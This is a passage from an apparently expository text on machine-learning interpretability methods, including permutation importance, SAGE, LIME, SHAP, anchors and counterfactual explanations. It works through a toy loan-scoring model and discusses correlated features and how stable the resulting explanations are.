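*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed the method under the name leave-one-covariate-out, as a way to measure importance without assuming that the model is correct. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that, with squared error, the method generalizes the change in R² from ordinary regression, up to scaling.

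Without x2, the best prediction for the toy model's target is 4 when x1 = 1 and 0 otherwise, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. Without x1, the best prediction is 1.5 or 2.5, depending on x2, and the error is 4.25. These errors are half the permutation importances, which are 1 for x2 and 8.5 for x1. The factor of two holds whenever the features are independent, both models are as good as possible and the loss is squared error. A model retrained without a feature makes the best prediction it can from the other features, while shuffling inserts a random value whose own variation adds as much error again.

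The ratio changes when features are correlated. If x1 and x2 are always equal, deleting just one and retraining the model does not worsen its predictions, so each has an importance of 0, even though together they determine the target completely.

### SAGE

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, designed SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) to deal with such cases by considering every subset of features. For each subset S, they define the predictive power

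v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))],

where f_∅ is the average prediction and f_S(x_S) is the average prediction for records whose features in S have the given values. The SAGE value of feature j is its Shapley value for v, where S runs over the subsets of the other features and d is the number of features:

SAGE_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

This amounts to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging each feature's gain. The toy model's two features can be added in two orders. If x1 comes first, the error falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a gain of 4, and adding x2 then removes the remaining 0.5. If x2 comes first, its gain is 0.25 and x1's is 4.25. The averages are 4.125 for x1 and 0.375 for x2, which add up to the total predictive power of 4.5.

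The differences between the measures are largest when the features duplicate each other:

| Measure | Independent features: x1 | Independent features: x2 | x1 = x2 always: x1 | x1 = x2 always: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Leave-one-feature-out | 4.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 4.125 | 0.375 | 3.125 | 3.125 |

In the last two columns, permutation importance still describes how the trained model uses each feature, though it relies on inputs that never occur. Leave-one-feature-out shows that either feature can be dropped if the other is kept. SAGE splits the credit equally, as it always does for two features that determine each other.

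With many features there are too many subsets to evaluate, so Covert and colleagues sample random orders. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the program can stop once the remaining uncertainty is small compared with the spread of the scores. Their algorithm also uses marginal instead of conditional removal, which is easier but departs from the definition when features are correlated. In the duplicate case, it would give x1 a score of 5 and x2 a score of 1.25, instead of 3.125 each. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut makes the scores reflect the information in each feature less and the model's mechanism more.

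SAGE as defined can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, simulated a target that depends on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6. The other feature still received a positive score. An exact calculation would give it 18 percent of the total, because it explains 36 percent of the variance on its own and gets that credit in one of the two orders in which the features can be added. They propose that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when it adds no information about the target beyond the other features. Leave-one-feature-out meets this requirement under ideal conditions, but SAGE does not.

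Covert and colleagues had noted this behaviour themselves and thought it desirable in some cases. Whether it is a fault depends on the use. A high score for a protein that merely accompanies the relevant one would mislead a scientist looking for drug targets, but someone who can take only one measurement would want to know that the companion is informative. The scores are a poor guide for choosing a whole set of features, however, because in the duplicate case both features have high SAGE values even though one is redundant. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar warning and cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen.

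### Scores from more than one model

Equally accurate models can rely on different features. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the models 5·x1 and 5·x2 both predict the toy model's target perfectly, as the toy model does. The permutation importance of x2 is 0 in the first, 12.5 in the second and 1 in the toy model. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models in a class that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model.

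They used this range to study the secret COMPAS score without querying it. They trained models to predict published COMPAS scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and examined how strongly the accurate ones relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that at least one accurate model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

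Software now lets analysts choose which kind of importance to measure. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) present *xplainfi*, an R package that computes permutation importance, leave-one-feature-out, SAGE and several variants, including conditional ones for correlated features. They distinguish a feature's importance to one fixed model, to a learning algorithm that may produce a different model from each sample, and to the best possible prediction function. Only the first can be measured without retraining. For the second, the package retrains on repeated subsamples, corrects its confidence intervals for the overlap between subsamples, and warns the user if there are fewer than 10 repetitions. The package omits the intervals that SAGE's own sampling algorithm provides, because nobody knows how often they contain the true value.

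An analyst who has trained several models can average their importance scores, or average their predictions and compute importance once for the combined model. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue for the second in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*. Averaging scores reduces random variation but leaves the models' own errors in place, and according to their analysis, those errors are the main source of inaccuracy in importance estimates for flexible models. Averaging predictions can cancel some of these errors. If the true value is 4 and two models predict 3 and 5, each has a squared error of 1, but their average prediction has none. They support their argument with benchmark datasets and protein measurements from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, though the advantage varies between importance measures.

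Their goal is to learn about the data. A bank that uses one model to decide on loans still has to examine that model, because the combined model may rely on different features.

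## Explaining a single prediction

A curve or score for a whole dataset doesn't explain why a bank approved or refused one applicant's loan. LIME, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactual explanations are four well-known ways to explain a single prediction. To compare them, suppose the toy model f = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 scores loan applicants, and the bank approves scores of at least 2.5. The model's four possible inputs are equally likely, so the average score is 2. An applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 scores 5, so the bank approves her loan.

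### LIME

LIME fits a small linear model to the original model's behaviour near one input. The analyst first describes the input by components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, whatever features the model itself uses. The program then makes many altered copies of the input. In each copy z it switches off a random selection of components, and a list z′ of ones and zeros records which remain. It queries the model on every copy, gives more weight to copies close to the original input x, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

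Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is a distance, σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complexity. In the usual version, g is a weighted sum of at most K components. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so the program selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the selected components by least squares.

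*Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

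For the loan applicant, switching a feature off means setting it to 0, so only four copies are possible. If all four have equal weight, the best fit is the global surrogate from the previous section, which has slopes of 4 and 1 and predicts 4.5 for her instead of 5. This fit isn't really local, because it gives every possible input the same weight.

### The width of the neighbourhood

A narrower neighbourhood changes the slopes. With straight-line distance and each of the four copies included once, the results are:

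| Width σ | Slope of x1 | Slope of x2 | Prediction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.96 | 1.96 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.46 | 1.46 | 4.86 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 1.12 | 4.62 |
| Equal weights | 4 | 1 | 4.50 |

As σ shrinks, the slopes approach 5 and 2, the effects of switching off each feature alone for this applicant. As σ grows, the slopes approach 4 and 1, the average effects over both values of the other feature. A fit with small σ is closer to the model at this input but describes fewer applicants.

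In LIME's software, the default width is ¾√n for n features, or about 2.7 for 13 features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider this too wide to be truly local. They tested six widths on five datasets with three kinds of classifier, and measured how far each surrogate's predicted probabilities were from the classifier's on 50,000 nearby points. For a random forest trained on wine data, LIME's error rose from 0.041 at the narrowest width to 0.545 at the widest. For a naive Bayes classifier on liver-patient data, the error was 0.449 at a width of 0.3 but only 0.023 at the widest setting, so no single default would suit both. The naive Bayes error was presumably low at the widest setting because the classifier's output was nearly constant over most of the larger region.

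Shrestha and colleagues' own method, HF-LIME, draws its points directly from the neighbourhood instead of sampling widely and giving distant points little weight. It also replaces the linear surrogate with a spline model, whose slopes can change at certain feature values. On average, its error was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's and 32 percent lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method. LEMON uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, so the comparison with it better measures what the spline adds. For a neural network on breast-cancer data at the default width, however, LEMON's error was lower, at 0.228 compared with 0.287 for HF-LIME. Shrestha and colleagues say that a spline model is about as interpretable as a linear one, but they tested only its fidelity, and a reader has to follow more terms than in a short list of weights.

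Other recent proposals also change the sampling or the surrogate. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local models from adversarial pairs, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a kind of decision tree. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists instability between repeated runs among LIME's problems, although the original paper called the method fairly robust to sampling noise. The survey also warns that fixing one problem can make another worse, for example when better locality requires more computation.

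Some explanations fail for reasons other than sampling. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches of the image on and off can't explain the prediction, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. When they are used to explain a prediction, the members are features, and the winnings of a set of features S are v(S), the model's average prediction when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. As with SAGE, a feature's Shapley value is its average gain over every order in which the features can be added. The gain of feature i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S contains the features added before it.

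For the applicant, v is 2 with no features known, 4 with only x1, 2.5 with only x2, and 5 with both. x1 adds 2 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.25. x2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.75. The two values sum to 3, the difference between her score of 5 and the mean of 2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to Shapley values computed in this way. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all explain a prediction as a base value plus one score per component. Adapting an earlier result from game theory, they proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this form with three properties:

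- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the prediction. The equally weighted LIME fit fails this test, because it adds up to 4.5.
- Missingness: a component absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall. For example, raising the toy model's interaction coefficient from 2 to 3 raises the score of x2 from 0.75 to 1.125.

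The theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't specify how to remove a feature. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional removal but usually approximated it by marginal removal. The two give the same result here because x1 and x2 are independent.

They also showed that a linear regression like LIME's produces exact Shapley values if each subset has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)],

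where d is the number of features and C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. This method is Kernel SHAP. With ten features, each subset of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and each subset of five has about 0.0014. LIME's weights, by contrast, simply fall as more components are switched off. The formula gives the empty and full sets infinite weight, so the regression has to match both exactly.

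In the toy example, those two conditions fix the base value at 2 and the sum of the scores at 3. The single-feature subsets alone would give scores of 2 and 0.5, which leaves 0.5 unassigned. Both subsets have the same weight, so the regression adds half of that 0.5 to each score, and the scores are again 2.25 and 0.75.

### The choice of background data

The mean of 2 depends on whom we compare the applicant with. If the background contains just one person, the Shapley values for the same model and the same applicant can be very different:

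| Background | Base value | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| (0, 1) only | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) only | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All four equally | 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The last row is the average of the other four. A feature gets no credit when the person in the background has the same value, since replacing it changes nothing.

The choice of background also affects Shapley values in models without interactions. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds four features, applied to the input (1, 2, 3, 4). With a background of zeros, the Shapley values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 background records of random values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Every score is negative because each feature's value is below its background average, even though the model adds all of them.

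A single reference input needs only one query per subset, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point. Zero, the mean and the median can give quite different explanations. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), Google's guidance recommends a single reference only when it is informative for the comparison. A refused applicant might learn more from a comparison with approved applicants than from one with the average applicant. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out that when the training set is the background, a feature can appear to protect an applicant against rejection merely because her value is better than average.

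Even with a fixed policy for choosing the background, drawing a small sample adds randomness. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, recomputed explanations five times, each with 100 background records, using four datasets and several kinds of model. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, the top three features from two runs on the same model had none in common, although the model was confident in its prediction. On the larger datasets, redrawing the background generally changed explanations more than retraining the model did, while on the smaller ones retraining usually changed them more.

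Summarising the background by clusters made the scores more consistent between runs, but could move them away from the scores based on all the training data, so stable scores may not be the ones the analyst wanted. Hwang and colleagues also caution that some of the variation between runs may come from Kernel SHAP's random choice of subsets, which they couldn't fully control.

### The cost of Shapley values

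Computing exact Shapley values for a model with d features takes 2^d queries for each pair of a prediction and a background record, which is more than a million queries for 20 features. On a credit dataset with only ten features, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions with 1,024 feature subsets and 100 background records, or about 920 million combinations.

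LIME avoids the exponential running time because the analyst sets the number of samples. In 2016, using 5,000 samples on a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees. It took around ten minutes for a large image network, because each query was slower.

Kernel SHAP can also work with a sample of the subsets. *Shapley Values* (2025) explains that if the features contribute independently to v, the sampled regression gives the exact Shapley values once it includes enough different subsets. Otherwise, accuracy depends on which subsets the program samples. Leverage SHAP, a 2025 method that *RelShap* (2026) describes, splits its budget equally among the subset sizes from 1 to d − 1. *Adalina* (2026) derives upper limits on the number of subset evaluations that two sampling schemes need for a given error. Both limits grow in proportion to d·log d. If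 everything else in the formula stays the same, going from 10 to 100 features multiplies these limits by 20 and the number of subsets by 2^90.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, obtained more accurate estimates by using decision trees. Their method, Tree MSR, evaluates v for a sample of subsets and trains boosted trees to predict v for the rest. Fast algorithms can compute the trees' Shapley values exactly. The method then uses subsets held out of training to estimate the error the trees introduced, and corrects the scores. This correction keeps the estimates unbiased even when the trees fit v badly, though a bad fit makes the estimates noisier.

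In a comparison on eight datasets, with 40 evaluations of v allowed per feature, Tree MSR's average squared error was 11 times lower than that of Permutation SHAP, which averages over random orders of the features, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's, and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. The gain over Kernel SHAP ranged from about 390-fold on NHANES, a US health survey dataset, to almost nothing on a real-estate dataset, where Leverage SHAP was the most accurate. With few evaluations, the trees have too few examples to learn from, and Kernel SHAP does better. For datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, because exact answers could not otherwise be computed. This may favour an estimator built from trees.

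All these estimates used a v defined by a single reference input. Faster estimation lets an analyst use a larger background sample, but it doesn't help them choose which inputs to include.

### Anchors

A list of scores doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. An anchor does, because it is a rule: if certain conditions hold, the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever the other features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, who had also created LIME, define it by its precision. A rule A that holds for the input x is an anchor if

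P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ τ,

where z is a randomly altered input and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. The share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule is its coverage. Among rules that are precise enough, the one with the highest coverage is the most useful.

In the toy model, the rule "x1 = 0" anchors the output 0 with a precision of 1 and a coverage of one half. Our applicant has x1 = 1, so this rule doesn't apply to her. The rule "x1 = 1" isn't an anchor for her score of 5, because half the applicants who satisfy it score 3. To anchor her score, we need the longer rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1", which covers a quarter of the inputs. If we explain the bank's decision instead of the score, "x1 = 1" is enough.

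The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Because sampling can only estimate a rule's precision, the search uses most of its queries at each step on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It stops when it has enough evidence that the precision is at least τ. This greedy search tends to find short rules, but not necessarily the one with the highest coverage.

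A short anchor can reveal strange behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a system that answers questions about photographs and found that, for one picture, the word "What" anchored the answer "dog". The system gave that answer even when asked about the floor.

The earlier paper *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explained boosted-tree models of income and hospital readmission. Two anchor rules per model covered 65 percent of the input space for income and 81 percent for readmission, with high precision. Anchors were more precise than LIME at any given coverage. However, LIME doesn't define where its explanations apply, so the researchers had to assume that each one covered all inputs within a certain distance.

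The precision guarantee holds only for the altered inputs the analyst chose to generate. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues pasted other pictures over everything outside the anchor, which produced unrealistic images. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method must divide continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no suitable rule if the precision requirement is too strict.

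### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan had she earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without requiring a company to disclose how its model works.

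To find an input x′ with the desired output y′, they solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term moves the prediction towards the target, and the second keeps x′ close to the original input. The program increases λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. This search uses gradients, but the definition doesn't require them, so an analyst with only query access can search in other ways. With 30 yes-or-no features, testing each change on its own takes 30 queries, and testing every pair takes another 435. The number of queries grows quickly if an outcome depends on many features at once.

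The result depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance-exam score and race. The network predicted below-average results for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. They then searched for the nearest student with an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, that student had a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range, and an exam score of 20.6. Grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so squared distance treats even a huge change in grades as small. They recommend dividing each change by the feature's typical spread and adding up the absolute values, which also favours changes to few features. With this distance, the nearest student had the same grade average and an exam score of 34.9.

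For the Black students in the example, the search also changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. It left race unchanged for the white students, even though the same network made their predictions. So a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores that feature.

Changing our loan applicant's x2 to 0 lowers the score to 3, and the bank still approves the loan. Changing only x1 to 0 lowers the score to 0, and the bank refuses. Changing both also leads to a refusal, but it is a larger change, so changing x1 alone is the nearest counterfactual.

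The nearest counterfactual isn't always the most useful, since it may depend on something the person can't change, such as becoming younor being of a different race. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several, taking into account what the person can change. Their method also treats features as if each could change alone. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise her income will have spent less time with her current employer, and her application may still fail if the model uses both features.

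### Comparing the answers

Some of the differences between these answers come from what we chose to explain. LIME and Shapley values explained the applicant's score, while the counterfactual explained the bank's decision. We can apply all four methods to the score, to the decision, and to the decision of a stricter bank that requires a score of 4, coding approval as 1 and refusal as 0:

| Method | Score of 5 | Approval at 2.5 | Approval at 4 |
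|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with equal weights, slopes of x1 and x2 | 4 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values of x1 and x2 | 2.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.375 and 0.375 |
| Anchor | x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 |
| Nearest change to a different output | x1 = 0 or x2 = 0 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 0 or x2 = 0 |

For approval at 2.5, x2 is irrelevant under all four methods. The numbers for x1 still differ because LIME's slope is the effect of switching x1 from 0 to 1, while the Shapley value is the difference between her approval and the average approval rate of one half.

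An anchor lists conditions that together are enough to keep the outcome, while a counterfactual gives one change that is enough to alter it. At the stricter bank, the anchor contains both features, and changing either one reverses the decision. An applicant who wants to stay approved there needs the anchor, because a single counterfactual such as "x1 = 0" does not show that losing x2 would also reverse the decision.

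## Correlated features and inputs the model never saw

The previous section compared the loan applicant with people who had only x1 or only x2. If the two features always occur together, no such people exist. The model still returns a score for these inputs, but no training example shows what that score should be.

An off-distribution input is one unlike the data the model learned from. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed creates such inputs whenever features depend strongly on each other. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

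### How models extrapolate

A model's predictions for inputs it never saw, such as pregnant men, depend on how its learning algorithm extends patterns beyond the data. Hooker and Mentch simulated a target that depends linearly on ten features, two of them strongly correlated. Those two and three independent features all had a true coefficient of 1, so the five should have tied for importance. Permutation importance ranked them correctly for a linear regression. For random forests and neural networks, it ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. When all ten features were independent, it gave the right order for all three kinds of model.

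A smaller simulation shows how the error arises. The target was x1 plus noise, and x2 had no influence but was strongly correlated with x1. Where there were data, a random forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x1. Almost no records had a high x1 and a low x2, so for such inputs each tree reused an average from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it had split on, and the forest's predictions depended on x2 as well. Shuffling x2 moves many records into this nearly empty region, which makes x2 look important. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions varied much more from one trained network to another in the regions without data.

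The choice of measure also mattered on real data. In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high on permutation importance but low when Hooker and Mentch shuffled its values and retrained the forest, presumably because other features, such as the season, carried much of the same information.

A correlation check can miss dependence between features. If x1 is spread evenly around zero and x2 = x1², their correlation is zero even though x1 determines x2 completely. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend also using a measure of non-linear dependence. They also warn that even independent features can produce unrealistic inputs if the analyst replaces their values with an evenly spaced grid. For example, if the data include one billionaire's income, most of the incomes on the grid will be ones that nobody in the data has.

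### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose the data contain only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), equally often. The toy model f = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 and another model, g = 5·x2, then give the same output for every record.

| Input (x1, x2) | Share of the data | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Half | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Half | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | None | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | None | 0 | 5 |

Marginal removal gives f and g different Shapley values, even though no test set from the same source could tell the models apart. The average prediction is 2.5 for both. For f at (1,1), fixing x1 at 1 and letting x2 vary gives an average of 4, while fixing x2 and letting x1 vary gives 2.5. So x1 adds 1.5 if it is fixed first and 2.5 if it is fixed second, which makes its Shapley value 2. The Shapley value of x2 is 0.5. For g, x1 adds nothing in either order, and x2 gets the full 2.5.

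With conditional removal, knowing that x1 = 1 implies that x2 = 1 too, so the average prediction rises to 5 as soon as either feature is known. The feature added first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1.25.

| Shapley values of x1 and x2 at (1, 1) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 2 and 0.5 | 0 and 2.5 |
| Conditional removal | 1.25 and 1.25 | 1.25 and 1.25 |

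In the first row, f and g differ only because of inputs that never occur. For any model that outputs 0 and 5 on the real data, a at (1,0) and b at (0,1), the marginal Shapley values are 1.25 + (a − b)/4 for x1 and 1.25 − (a − b)/4 for x2. If a were 1,000 and b were 0, the scores would be 251.25 and −248.75, for a prediction of 5. A model's owner can exploit such off-distribution queries to make explanations misleading.

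### The function or the information in the data

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should describe the function, as marginal removal does, or the information in the data, as conditional removal does. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational".

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the main argument for explaining the function. They treat the model as a mechanism whose inputs cause its output, regardless of what the features cause in the world. To find out what one input does, an analyst should set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally would, as marginal removal does. Conditional removal can give credit to a feature that the function does not use. They prove this on the same two-row data with a model that returns x1, where x2 gets half the credit. Likewise,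 x1 gets half the credit for g's prediction.

Marginal removal seems the natural choice for explaining a refused loan to the applicant, who wants to know what the bank's model did. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested this with a logistic regression that predicted defaults on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

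That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the marginal ranking was bound to do better. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is reset to that average. The test also assumed that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

Critics object to marginal removal because it relies on inputs such as (1,0). *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) lists this as an important difference between the two approaches. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland argued for conditional removal in risk management because marginal removal can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores, such as the 251.25 above.

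The best argument for describing the data is that f and g give the same output on every real case, so a scientist learns nothing about the world from a difference between their explanations. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones, because genes the Lasso had dropped could still get credit. The choice of model caused part of the difficulty, though. An elastic net, a related regression that keeps several correlated genes, spreads the credit without conditional removal.

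But crediting unused features can also mislead. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional removal gave importance to body mass index, which the model had never received. Including body mass index in the explanation also reduced the relative importance of the other features, so the scores depended on which features the analyst chose to list. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a linear model in which a feature with a coefficient of zero scores as high as one the model uses. Crediting unused features can help someone check whether a model relies indirectly on a protected attribute that its designers left out, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks for correlated substitutes exist.

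Conditional removal is also hard to compute. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that it is highly sensitive to sparse data. If nobody else in the data has the applicant's exact income, averaging over people with that income returns her own prediction, so her income alone seems to explain her whole prediction. Analysts usually avoid this by modelling how the features depend on each other, but errors in that second model affect the explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both kinds of removal.

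Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, which seems right. If the bank might one day receive an applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, it matters that f would score her 3 and g would score her 0, and conditional removal hides this difference. The difference has no practical consequence if no such applicant can exist.

### Conditional permutation importance

Permutation importance has a conditional version, which replaces a feature's value with one drawn from records whose other features are the same or similar. In the two-row data, a record with x2 = 1 can only have x1 = 1, so the replacement changes nothing and both features score 0 in both models. Ordinary permutation importance, as calculated earlier, gives x2 a score of 1 in f and 12.5 in g.

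Conditional permutation gives both features no credit, while conditional Shapley values give them equal credit. Conditional permutation redraws a feature given all the others, so it measures only what the feature adds to them. Conditional Shapley values also redraw the others given the feature, so a feature gets credit for the information it carries about them. Molnar and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulated linear model that used two of its features. Conditional permutation identified only one of the two as relevant, because the other added no information about the target. A conditional version of SAGE gave credit to every feature, including those the model didn't use.

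Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation or retraining, which they found ranked features similarly. They prove that for a linear regression with linearly related features, a feature's conditional importance is proportional to its squared coefficient times the variance left in it after predicting it from the others. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19 percent of the variance is left, so the importance of each falls to 19 percent of its ordinary value. A relevant feature may therefore score low because it is redundant.

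Shuffling correlated features together avoids this problem. If the analyst shuffles x1 and x2 as a pair, every shuffled record is still (0,0) or (1,1), and the importance of the pair is 12.5 for both f and g. Molnar and colleagues describe a study in which researchers predicted personality traits from 1,821 smartphone measurements and scored the importance of groups such as app usage and music listening. Grouping works best when the groups mean something to the reader and features in different groups are only weakly related. For effect curves, accumulated local effects reduce extrapolation without grouping.

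### Equally accurate models, different explanations

The models f and g are an extreme case of what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict about equally well. Correlated features make the effect common. When boosted trees are trained on two correlated features, the one chosen for the first split absorbs much of the signal they share, leaving less for the other to add. A different random seed can reverse their roles.

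Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that when features are collinear, meaning correlated with each other, no ranking of them can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking places it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

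They assume that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. With marginal removal, f and g are such models. A complete ranking has to put either x1 or x2 above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it has to use the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The general four-line proof uses the same argument.

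This is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but Lean can only confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumption. Since the conclusion follows almost immediately, how often the assumption holds matters more. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold when the correlated features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them changes neither the distribution of the data nor how the algorithm treats them. They acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal.

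Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.7, a difference of 0.2 between the features' true coefficients was enough to stop the ranking from reversing between models. The results conflict at a correlation of 0.9, where one table gives a reversal rate of 48 percent for the same difference and another gives zero.

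Their survey still suggests that the problem is common. They trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of the datasets. They counted a pair as unstable if its order reversed at least 10 percent of the time. When they varied the model settings on eight of the datasets, the share with unstable rankings ranged from 50 to 75 percent.

They propose averaging importance scores across many models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate, which gives up completeness. They claim in their summary that averaging 25 models reduces reversals to below 1 percent. But in their simulations the rate with 25 models was between 3 and 4 percent, and for one pair of tumour measurements in a breast-cancer dataset it was 29.8 percent.

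Caraker and colleagues extend the theorem to conditional Shapley values for features with equal causal effects and symmetric causal positions. The extension still requires models that rank the features differently. In the two-row data, conditional removal gives x1 and x2 equal scores in both f and g, so the result is faithful and stable but not complete. Their experiments on conditional Shapley values used a mode of the SHAP software that, as they acknowledge, doesn't implement those values exactly.

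The theorem also doesn't prevent a bank from explaining one fixed model. A ranking for f can be faithful and complete, and it stays the same until the bank retrains.

### When the model generalises badly

A correct explanation of a model may still be wrong about the world, as with the boosted trees trained on 20 noise features. In another simulation by Molnar and colleagues, the target depended on nine features but not on x1. They trained a random forest on 100 records and plotted its partial dependence on x1, then repeated this with new samples and newly trained forests. The curves varied from one forest to the next, which a single curve would not show.

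Testing many features makes false discoveries more likely. If an analyst tests 50 irrelevant features independently at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will seem important.

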